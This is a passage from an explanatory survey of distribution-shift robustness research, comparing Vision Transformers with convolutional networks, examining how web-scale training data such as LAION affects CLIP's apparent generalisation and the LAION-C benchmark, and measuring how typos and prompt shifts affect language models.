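Paul and Chen compared Vision Transformers with BiT models, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error was 45.5 for ViT L-16, which has 305 million parameters, and 58.3 for BiT-m r101x3, a convolutional network with 388 million.

The Transformer's lead over the BiT model varied by type of corruption. At the highest severity, the Transformer classified 52.8% of snowy images correctly and the BiT model 36.5%. Under Gaussian noise, the scores were much closer, at 39.1% and 36.3%. The Transformers did poorly on low-contrast images. ViT L-16 scored 18.9% and ViT L-32, which uses larger patches, scored 8.8%, while the largest BiT model scored 24.4%. Paul and Chen do not settle on a cause.

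"Vision Transformers are Robust Learners" is best known for reporting that ViT L-16 scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A. That is 2.7 times the accuracy of BiT-m r101x3, a convolutional network of comparable size, which scored 10.4% according to the figures in the paper's appendix. The paper instead gives the ratio as 4.3, which would put BiT-m r101x3 at 6.5%. That is close to the 6.4% scored by BiT-m r101x1, which has only 45 million parameters.

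Even that lead depends on how the experimenter prepares the test images. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) tested public versions of the same two designs on ImageNet-A. With a standard procedure for resizing and cropping, BiT-R101x3 scored 27.1% and ViT-L/16 scored 47.1%. The paper's supplement repeats the test with the same weights, but with the image preparation that a public model library recommends for each network. BiT-R101x3 then led with 53.1%, and ViT-L/16 scored 46.4%.

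### Matching size, data and training

The models in the early comparisons differed in more than architecture. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that other studies had compared ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a Transformer that has 86 million. The Transformers had also been trained with heavy data augmentation (random distortions and mixtures of the training images), while the convolutional networks had not.

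Bai and colleagues therefore compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with about 22 million parameters. Both trained only on ImageNet, for 100 passes through the data, and reached almost the same ordinary accuracy: 76.9% and 76.8%. On ImageNet-A, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. Giving ResNet-50 the Transformer's full recipe raised its score to 4.5%, and the best recipe they found for it gave 6.3%. On ImageNet-C, the best ResNet-50 had an error of 52.3, against 48.0 for DeiT-S. (These errors seem to lack the usual AlexNet weighting, so they are not comparable with the mean corruption errors above.)

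In another experiment, ResNet-50 was trained to imitate DeiT-S's predictions, to see whether it would pick up the Transformer's robustness. It scored 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while a DeiT-S trained to imitate a ResNet-50 scored 10.9%, far above its teacher. This is good evidence that something in the Transformer's design matters for robustness. But the lead on ImageNet-A shrank when DeiT-S was trained for longer and compared with ResNet-101, which has twice the parameters and similar accuracy on ordinary images. After 300 passes through the training data, DeiT-S scored 19.2% and ResNet-101 scored 17.6%.

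A Transformer also did best on ImageNet-C, which avoids the selection problem of ImageNet-A. In *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022) improved a ResNet-50 step by step. A Transformer-style training recipe, a module that reweights the network's feature channels, and a change in how the network shrinks the image raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 38.8% to 52.1%. A small Vision Transformer trained with the same recipe reached 58.0%. The improved ResNet-50 and the Transformer both scored about 80% on ordinary images. The changes closed 13 of the 19 points between the original ResNet-50 and the Transformer on corrupted images.

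Tang and colleagues reached the opposite ranking in their RobustART benchmark, placing convolutional networks above Transformers overall on natural and system noise. They trained 49 designs for 100 passes through the training data with the same basic augmentation, varying only the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Convolutional networks took the top five places on both ImageNet-C, where ResNeXt-101 led, and system noise. On ImageNet-A, however, the Transformer Swin-B came first.

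But the shared recipe did not suit both families equally well. It left ViT-B/16 with only 66.7% accuracy on clean images and a score of 30.0 on ImageNet-C, where higher is better. With a recipe designed for Transformers, the same architecture reached 75.1% and 41.5. That matched ResNet-50's 41.4 on ImageNet-C, although ViT-B/16 is more than three times as large. Dropout alone, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the Transformer's score from 29.9 to 40.5. RobustART's ranking therefore applies to lightly regularised training on ImageNet alone.

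Pinto and colleagues took the other approach and kept each model's own training recipe. They also added ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses design choices and training methods from Transformers but has no attention. Swin is a Transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. All the models in the table were pre-trained on ImageNet-21k. Scores are accuracies in percent, with standard image preparation.

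| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | -V2 | -R | -A | -Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 88 | 85.5 | 75.4 | 62.5 | 52.6 | 48.6 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 | 84.7 | 74.7 | 59.6 | 49.7 | 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 196 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 | 85.8 | 76.7 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 | 84.4 | 74.3 | 61.5 | 47.1 | 46.0 |

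At the smaller size, ConvNeXt led Swin on every set. At the larger size, the two were within 1.3 points of each other on all four shifted sets, and Swin-L led on ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt was also slightly more accurate on ordinary images, which accounts for part of its lead. Pinto and colleagues did not test ImageNet-C, but Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on it of 59.1% for the smallest ConvNeXt and 58.1% for DeiT-S, which is somewhat smaller and less accurate on clean images. The two models kept almost the same share of their clean accuracy, 72% for ConvNeXt and 73% for DeiT-S.

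The early claim that Vision Transformers are more robust than convolutional networks still holds against older ResNets, but modern convolutional networks have largely removed the advantage. Pre-training data made a much bigger difference than the choice between Swin and ConvNeXt. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k raised each model's ImageNet-A score by 15 to 17 points, while the two designs differed by less than 3. Without ImageNet-21k, ConvNeXt-B scored 35.8% and Swin-B scored 34.4%. With it, they scored 52.6% and 49.9% under the recommended image preparation.

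Plain Vision Transformers may benefit more than ResNets from pre-training on ImageNet-21k. In Tang and colleagues' tests, this pre-training raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 3.8% to 23.1% for ViT-B/16 and from 2.1% to 8.1% for ResNet-50. The comparison doesn't control for model size, since ViT-B/16 is larger than ResNet-50.

### Shape, texture and shortcuts

One proposed reason for the Transformers' early lead is that they recognise objects by overall shape, while convolutional networks rely on local texture. Pinto and colleagues tested this with pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. ViT-L/16 had the highest accuracy, 47.2%. But the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 30.8%, almost the same as the convolutional ConvNeXt-B at 30.6%, and Swin-B, also a Transformer, scored only 27.0%. These results suggest that attention alone does not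 produce a preference for shape.

The score also doesn't predict how well a model handles a new style. BiT-R152x4 scored 37.2% on the conflicting pictures, ten points above Swin-B, but on the drawings and toys of ImageNet-R it scored 47.6% and Swin-B scored 59.6%. Swin-B was still ahead when each model used its recommended image preparation.

A second experiment shows that attention can discard useful evidence. Pinto and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. In training, each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle, so either could give the answer. At test time they randomised either the photograph or the digit. Nearly all the models still scored close to 100% with random photographs but fell to about 50%, which is chance, with random digits. Both Transformers and convolutional networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle. ViT-L/16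 was only a slight exception, scoring 95.7% with random photographs and 52.8% with random digits. A Transformer's attention maps showed the weight concentrating around the digit in the later layers.

In ordinary photographs, the background can be a shortcut of this kind. Pinto and colleagues put objects on backgrounds from their own class and then on backgrounds from a random class. The change lowered accuracy by 4.0 points for ViT-L/16, 4.5 for Swin-L and 2.9 for ConvNeXt-XL. Paul and Chen had reported that Transformers depend less on backgrounds than BiT models do. In their results, ViT-L/16 was more accurate than BiT on both kinds of background, but it lost 6.8 points from the change while BiT lost 4.6, so by this measure the Transformer depended more on the background.

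### Attention as a filter

Zhou and colleagues propose that attention groups patches of the same object and suppresses the rest. Similar patches have matching queries and keys, so they exchange information and their vectors grow more alike. Noise that differs from patch to patch then averages out, as in the calculation above.

To look for evidence that grouping image patches filters out noise, researchers fed Gaussian noise into a small Vision Transformer. After every layer, they measured how many distinct groups the patch vectors formed and how much of the noise remained. Both fell together through the middle layers. In ResNet-50, the noise fell less, and mostly where the network reduces the image's resolution. These results fit the proposal but do not establish that grouping causes the filtering.

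Changing the model's design is a stronger test. Zhou and colleagues built Fully Attentional Networks, which also apply attention across feature channels, the separate numbers that make up each patch vector. Channels that vary together reinforce one another, and isolated ones lose influence. This raised the small Transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 61.7%, and a more efficient version reached 64.6%. Accuracy on clean images rose less, from 79.9% to 81.3% with the first version and 82.5% with the second, so general improvement doesn't explain all of the gain on ImageNet-C.

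Some of the benefit doesn't require attention between channels. When Zhou and colleagues replaced that attention with the simpler reweighting module from their ResNet-50 experiment, the network scored 62.0%. That module had given ResNet-50 its largest single gain, from 43.9% to 50.1%. Suppressing unhelpful channels seems to help both Vision Transformers and convolutional networks.

Swin is harder to explain with this theory, because it has attention but its smallest version scored 55.4% on ImageNet-C, below the 59.1% of the attention-free ConvNeXt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Swin's windows cause the lower score. Softmax weights must add up to one, so in a window that contains only background, all the weight goes to background. However, Tang and colleagues found Swin more robust than plain Vision Transformers to natural noise under their shared training recipe, so which of these two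 designs is more robust also depends on training.

### Five kinds of attention in fog

If the rule that sets the weights matters, changing it should change robustness. Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, compared five rules in small Vision Transformers:

- **Softmax** makes the weights that each patch gives out add up to one.
- **Sigmoid** sets every weight separately, so the patches do not compete.
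- **Linear** attention replaces softmax with a function that is cheaper for long inputs.
- **Cosine** attention compares the directions of queries and keys and ignores their lengths.
- **Doubly stochastic** attention makes the weights each patch receives add up to one as well, by rescaling the rows and columns of the weight table in turn. No single patch can then dominate the whole image.

Synthetic fog was added to the training images, the test images, or both. The table gives accuracy in percent, first for softmax attention and then for doubly stochastic attention. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

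| Dataset | No fog | Fog in training only | Fog in testing only | Fog in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6 / 88.0 | 81.0 / 81.0 | 67.0 / 67.2 | 81.5 / 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 / 59.2 | 49 / 46 | 33.5 / 29 | 52 / 48.5 |
| Imagenette | 77 / 75.3 | 70 / 68.5 | 63 / 63.5 | 73 / 75.2 |

Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues call doubly stochastic attention the most robust because it usually kept the largest share of its fog-free accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with fog in both training and testing, it kept 81.9% and softmax kept 80.0%. But softmax was more accurate in every CIFAR-100 condition, so it would be the better choice there for a user who needs correct answers in fog. When models trained on clean images were tested in fog, doubly stochastic attention kept a smaller share than softmax on CIFAR-100 and a slightly larger share on the other two datasets.

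The other attention rules offered no consistent advantage. Sigmoid attention was less accurate than softmax in every condition. Linear attention's accuracy fell to 1% on CIFAR-10 when the training images were foggy. Guessing would give 10%, so this looks like a failed training run, which Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues attribute to unstable gradients. They switched from Gaussian noise to fog because noise produced little difference between the rules. The corruption was therefore chosen partly because it separated the models, and many of the gaps are under one percentage point.

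### Recent models

Newer vision models learn general features from very large image collections, often without labels. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, including Meta's 2025 model DINOv3, by freezing each model and training only a linear classifier on its features. The table compares versions with 307 million parameters, using features from the final layer. The first three columns use CIFAR-10 images, and the last uses sketches from DomainNet, a collection of images of objects in several styles.

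| Model | Clean | Motion blur | Speckle noise | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, trained with labels | 94.9 | 79.5 | 74.5 | 45.1 |
| DINOv2 | 99.0 | 87.4 | 85.3 | 73.9 |
| DINOv3 | 98.8 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 77.4 |
| AIMv2 | 98.1 | 87.5 | 76.2 | 79.4 |

The newer models' features hold more usable information about sketched and blurred objects than the older ViT's do. Their scores are much higher on sketches and about 8 points higher on blur. On speckle noise, the two DINO models scored 11 and 14 points higher than the older ViT, but AIMv2 scored less than 2 points higher. DINOv3 improved on DINOv2 for noise and sketches but barely for blur. These scores are not directly comparable with those on the ImageNet sets, because Odonnat and colleagues appear to have trained a separate classifier for each column, using images of the same kind as the test images.

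They also tested a true distribution shift by training the classifier on clean CIFAR-10 features and testing it on corrupted images. As the corruption grew more severe, the layer with the most useful features moved earlier in the network, and the advantage of using that layer instead of the final one increased. They needed the test labels to find the best layer, so the gain is an upper limit. Still, for some badly corrupted images, earlier layers hold evidence for the right class that a classifier on the final layer fails to use, which means that those wrong answers arise late in the model.

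## Whether web-scale training makes shifted images familiar

The huge image collections used to train newer vision models contain sketches, cartoons and blurred pictures as well as clean photographs. A model trained on them may classify a sketch correctly because it has generalised from photographs, or because it has already seen thousands of sketches. The test score is the same in both cases, but only generalisation would help with a kind of image missing from the training data.

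### Why CLIP did so well

OpenAI trained its CLIP models on 400 million images with captions. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) compared them with ImageNet classifiers on seven natural shifts. Without training on ImageNet's labels, CLIP reduced the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the shifted sets by up to 75%.

OpenAI then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Almost all of the effective robustness disappeared, mainly because a model with a higher ImageNet score is expected to do better on the shifted sets too.

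CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in the amount of training data, the kind of images, the use of captions and the loss function. To separate these causes, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared training on captions with training on class labels for the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, using their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags as captions. The captions gave no extra effective robustness, but the comparison covers only weak models, since the best caption-trained model reached just 31.5% on ImageNet. Miller and colleagues had found that the amount of data only moves models along the accuracy line, so Fang and colleagues ruled it out as a cause. They concluded that CLIP's robustness came almost entirely from its more diverse images.

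*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of captioned images, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints.

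Models trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell between the accuracy lines of models trained on 15 million images from either source alone, so mixing the sources did not combine their strengths. Models trained on all 30 million images stayed on almost the same line as the smaller mixture, so the extra data did not make up for a less suitable source.

Training data can also explain apparent robustness in models trained on neither captions nor LAION. Shi and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers had an effective robustness of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2, a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test, when CIFAR-10 was the only reference. Adding ImageNet as a second reference reduced this to 0.6 points.

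### Removing familiar images

None of this shows whether CLIP had learned from varied photographs or had seen images like those in the tests. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first searched LAION for near-duplicates of the test images. They found them for 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, 1% of ImageNet-R and none of ObjectNet. A CLIP model classified about 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, against 35% of the sketches least similar to anything in LAION. However, sketches with close matches online may also show common objects in a conventional way, which would make them easier to classify.

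They therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. Let $s(t,x)$ be the similarity of test image $t$ and training image $x$, measured by comparing their vectors in an existing CLIP model. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image $x$ with

$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x').$$

For ImageNet-Sketch, the procedure removed 8.3 million of about 200 million LAION images, leaving none closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training photograph. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so close matches explained only a small part of CLIP's lead.

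But the procedure deleted only images resembling particular test images. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, it deleted similar dog sketches but left many sketches of other things. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues later estimated that at least 6.4% of a training set pruned this way still consisted of renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics.

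In this second study, they removed the whole rendition style from the training data. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the unlabelled images. They set the classifiers strictly enough that 98% of the images accepted as natural in a validation sample really were natural. This left 57 million natural images, mostly photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed photographs and renditions. The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on three sets of the same size.

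| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing the renditions from the training data cut accuracy on renditions by more than half, and putting some back restored it. Accuracy on photographs barely changed, so the filtered training set was not simply worse overall. The ratio between the first and third models' accuracy on renditions also stayed stable for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the apparent generalisation of web-trained models an illusion and explicitly revise their 2023 conclusion.

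That conclusion applies better to changes of style than to natural shifts in general. On ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which consist mainly of photographs, the model trained without renditions had about the same effective robustness as models trained on unfiltered LAION. Web photographs may still help with new backgrounds and viewpoints, but the experiment did not test this by removing such photographs from the training data.

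Models also generalise somewhat between styles. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen styles and tested them on sketches. Models trained almost entirely on photographs were 19.5% accurate. Adding clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised accuracy to 30.1%, and also including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. The other styles alone therefore gave a little under half of the total gain. Adding other styles did not help on Quickdraw, a set of very simple line drawings.

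Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes to the training data and tested the model on sketches of other classes. Accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches at all. The model may have learned that every sketch belongs to one of the classes it had seen as sketches, which were still among the possible answers. When the added sketches showed classes that were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. These results come from a convolutional image encoder, but checks with two small Transformers agreed with them.

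When a model's training images are secret, benchmark designers can collect new test images, as in *MMBench-Live* (2026), a continually updated test for models that handle both images and text. New images are less likely to duplicate training images, but a new sketch can still resemble the training data in style.

### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to invent distortions that the web would not contain. They reasoned that LAION already includes blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images, so ImageNet-C no longer tests a model on unfamiliar damage. They sorted ImageNet validation photographs into 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", and applied six distortions at five intensities. With 273 photographs per class, this gives 131,040 images.

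The study tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, 19 students classified distorted images in 11,400 laboratory trials. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons.

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five intensities. Guessing would score about 6%. The last two columns give the highest score among the 18 models with published averages, and the best person's score.

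| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Best model | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other photographs of similar colour replace each tile of a grid | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Vertical Lines | Short line segments replace the image's detail | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and colours separate | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker | 98.6 | 63.4 |
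| Geometric Shapes | Circles, stars and squares cover the image | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | Small patches from other photographs cover the image | 53.4 | 35.7 |

The top model overall was EVA-G, a large Vision Transformer, with an average of 67.5%. ResNet-50 scored 19.9% and GPT-4o 54.1%.

To test whether scores were low because the distortions had destroyed the information needed to classify the images, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large Vision Transformer on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images altered by the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 24.6% to 67.4% on Stickers, and reached about 90% or more on the other four. Most of the images can therefore still be classified correctly, though perhaps from cues that have little to do with the object.

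The highest intensities are a partial exception. After fine-tuning, accuracy at those intensities was 47.7% on Mosaic and 14.3% on Stickers. The Stickers figure is uncertain because the paper's Stickers scores by intensity do not average to its overall Stickers scores.

### Harder or less familiar

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is. One is that they easily found images like ImageNet-C's in LAION by searching for terms related to its corruptions. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar, but it doesn't show that LAION-C is unfamiliar. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established genres online, and the code for LAION-C's Glitched distortion drew on a public program for making glitch art.

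Their second reason is that models score lower on LAION-C than on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but a test can become harder without becoming less familiar. Darkening ordinary photographs until they were almost black would reduce accuracy to chance, although the web is full of dark pictures. Li and colleagues also made LAION-C hard on purpose, tuning each distortion so that either people or a medium-sized Vision Transformer would do no better than chance at the highest intensity. At that level, the stickers cover about 92% of the object. If low accuracy measured unfamiliarity, Luminance Checkerboard would hardly count as unfamiliar, since one model scored 98.6% on it.

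The third measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), converts every image into a vector of features and compares the mean and spread of the vectors in two collections. Li and colleagues found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. FID is better evidence than difficulty because it does not depend on whether models answer correctly. But it does depend on the CLIP model that computes the features, and stronger damage of any kind can increase it.

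FID also compares whole collections, so it can miss a small but important group of training images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that renditions make up only about 8% to 14% of LAION, yet removing them cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. A test set can therefore be far from LAION on average even if LAION contains millions of images like those in the test set. A direct test would be to find and remove mosaics, glitches and similar pictures from LAION, then retrain the model.

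The scores offer some support for Li and colleagues. A base-sized Vision Transformer pre-trained on ImageNet-21k scored 47.1% on LAION-C, while one pre-trained on LAION scored 36.4%. If LAION had made these distortions familiar, the second model would probably have done better. The comparison is rough because the LAION model also used larger patches. The large gains from fine-tuning also suggest that pre-training had not fully prepared the model for these images, but there is no matching experiment on ImageNet-C.

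LAION-C is probably less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is, but how much less is unknown. The two benchmarks rank models similarly. Across 40 models, their Kendall rank correlation was 0.66, which means that about 83% of model pairs came out in the same order on both.

### What the human scores show

The best models matched people on three of the distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. Li and colleagues call this a reversal, since people had far outperformed models on distorted images a few years earlier. But people still beat every model on Vertical Lines at the highest intensity.

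Each student seems to have seen only two distortions, so the "best person" on each distortion is the best of about six students working under time pressure, while the best model comes from a much larger group. More people or more viewing time might raise the human scores, but probably not by enough to explain the gaps of 35 and 41 points on Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes.

Higher accuracy does not mean that the models recognise objects as people do. Li and colleagues compared the errors of models and people using error consistency,

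$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. For example, if a model and a person are each right on 60% of the images, independent errors would give agreement on 52%. If they actually agree on 64%, $\kappa$ is 0.25. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images. The values for LAION-C ran from about 0 to 0.45, so many of the images that defeated people did not defeat the models, and the reverse.

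One likely reason is the background. When stickers hide nearly all of a fish, a model may still identify it from traces of water around it. That counts as correct on LAION-C, but the same model could fail on a fish lying on a kitchen table. Training methods may also matter, since some models, including EVA, learn by predicting hidden parts of images, which is close to practice for Stickers. Training method cannot be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2, which trains in a similar way, scored 43.8% on Stickers and only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

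Low consistency is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with one another. Li and colleagues could not measure that agreement because they collected only one human answer per image. Some of the disagreement may come from hurried or careless answers rather than from a different way of seeing.

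## How language Transformers respond to changed text

A typing error first affects how a word splits into tokens. Many models split words using byte-pair encoding. Before training, a program starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair in a large body of text. Each joined string becomes a token. Common words end up as one token, and rare strings stay in several pieces.

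"Assembly" is normally a single token. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), an extra "s" turns it into "asssembly", which splits into "ass" and "sembly". The first piece has an unrelated meaning. The second is an intermediate piece that the tokenizer created while building a longer token. In correctly spelled text it is nearly always merged into the full word, so the model gets little training on its vector. The typo therefore replaces one familiar vector with two misleading ones and shifts every later token by one position.

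A misspelled word can split into misleading pieces even when those pieces are common. For example, *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) misspells "young" as "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg". *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a test of two French versions of BERT on misspelled words from legal, medical and email texts. The average cosine similarity between the tokens of the wrong and right spellings was only 0.19 to 0.39, where 1 means the same direction. *TokSuite* (2025) reports that single-character errors tend to affect tokenisers that keep whole words together more than those that always use small pieces, because the small pieces change less.

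Attention then carries the damage to other words. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that the fragments of broken-up words often drew more attention than their share of the text. To test whether this attention caused the errors, they gave four open models arithmetic problems with swapped letters and restored parts of the clean computation. Restoring only the attention weights lowered accuracy, clearly so in three models. Restoring only the token vectors gave a clear gain in just one. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Correct weights help little when the vectors they combine are wrong, and the models seem to need some attention on the fragments to reconstruct the word.

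### The cost of typing errors

*Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi, 2025) tests models on spelling mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history in six languages. The researchers collected pairs of words that differed by one character and put the wrong versions into test sentences, changing roughly one word in eight. Their filters would also let through ordinary edits, such as "is" to "in". Nine older models, with 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, lost between 2.3 and 4.3 points on average across three tasks.

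The loss was about 5 points for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and under 1 point for recognising what a user wants, such as booking a restaurant. For finding names in text, the loss ranged from about 2 points to more than 8, but a keyboard simulator produced the typos for this task because Wikipedia's edit history contains few misspelled names. Model size explained little of the variation. Within the mT5 family, the largest model lost the least, 2.27 points, and the smallest came second with 2.47. However, the smallest model had less accuracy to lose because it was much less accurate on clean text.

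Zhu and colleagues report much larger drops in accuracy for newer models. They introduced one typo into 10% of the words, either replacing a character with one from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. The table gives average accuracy in percent over four benchmarks: reading comprehension (BoolQ), everyday physics (PIQA), choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) and grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K).

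| Model | Clean | Wrong key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning increases the damage. The evidence is weak, because GPT-5.4 answered only 100 questions per benchmark, and on PIQA reasoning halved the loss from wrong keys.

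Swapping characters can change the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, for example by turning 48 into 84. A model that solves the altered problem correctly is still marked wrong, so some of the arithmetic failures do not show a lack of robustness. Among GSM8K problems that the open models had solved, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, against 33% when it did not.

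Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, avoided this fault. They removed apostrophes or accents from French questions, or added keyboard errors, but left all numbers unchanged and had people check a sample. In the stronger condition, with accent or keyboard changes in 10% of words and missing apostrophes in 5%, six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families lost only 0.6 to 1.8 points on average. Keyboard errors did the most harm. Even if they caused all of the largest average loss, that model would have lost about 5 points to them.

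Altered numbers cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies, because Qwen3.5-9B lost about 17 points on both PIQA and HellaSwag, where numbers matter little. The scoring methods may also contribute. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues had the models write their answers, so a garbled prompt could also lead to a reply in the wrong format.

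The effect of typos also depends on the task. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the accuracy of Qwen models hardly changed on sentence inference with 10% noise, but fell from about 40% to 27% on multi-step arithmetic with 70% noise. Models have since become less sensitive to typos in arithmetic in at least one respect. When 10% of words contained wrong-key typos, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off solved 93% of the GSM8K problems, down from 97%, while Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70% to 52%. On PIQA, however, GPT-5.4 fell from 95% to 79%.

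### Changes that leave the spelling intact

Correctly spelled text can also differ from the training text, and then a spelling checker is no help.

| What changes | Example | Effect on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Film reviews, then restaurant reviews | Different words indicate praise or blame |
| Period | "Corona" before and after 2020 | Old words gain new meanings |
| Dialect | "Pants" in Britain and in the United States | One word names different things |
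| User population | Students, then programmers | The mix of requests changes |
| Task wording | "Is this review positive?", then "Would the writer go again?" | The same task arrives as a different instruction |

A new topic or user population can be a pure covariate shift, while a new period or dialect can also bring concept shift.

Early evidence on such changes was encouraging. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, split or paired seven text datasets so that training and test texts differed in topic, style or source. On a test of sentence similarity, an LSTM, an older network that processes words one after another, lost more than 35% of its score, while RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pre-training data, improved slightly. A BERT model fine-tuned on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations,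 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face talk. The shift may still have lowered the score on letters, if letters are easier than telephone conversations.

Larger versions of BERT did not have smaller performance gaps between familiar and shifted text. RoBERTa did better than BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute partly to its larger and more diverse pre-training data. The amount of data alone cannot explain why pre-trained Transformers beat older models, because BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, a set of word vectors used in several of the weaker models, was trained on about 840 billion.

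Later benchmarks used other pairs of datasets and found larger losses. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) cites GLUE-X, a 2023 benchmark on which language models often lost about 20%. Seegmiller and Preum object that such benchmarks assume a shift between two datasets without measuring it.

### Prompts from other users, places and months

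Seegmiller and Preum built LENS, a framework that measures distribution shift and its effect. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They divided the English prompts by time, by user group (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by location (nine places, including California, Paris and Tokyo).

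They then fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts and replies from one slice of the data and tested them on prompts from another. They compared each fine-tuned model with an "oracle", the same base model fine-tuned on data from the test slice. For each of 192 pairings, both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picked the better answer. They measured the shift with MAUVE, a score of how similar two collections of text are. Two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

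| Split | MAUVE | Lost to the oracle | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
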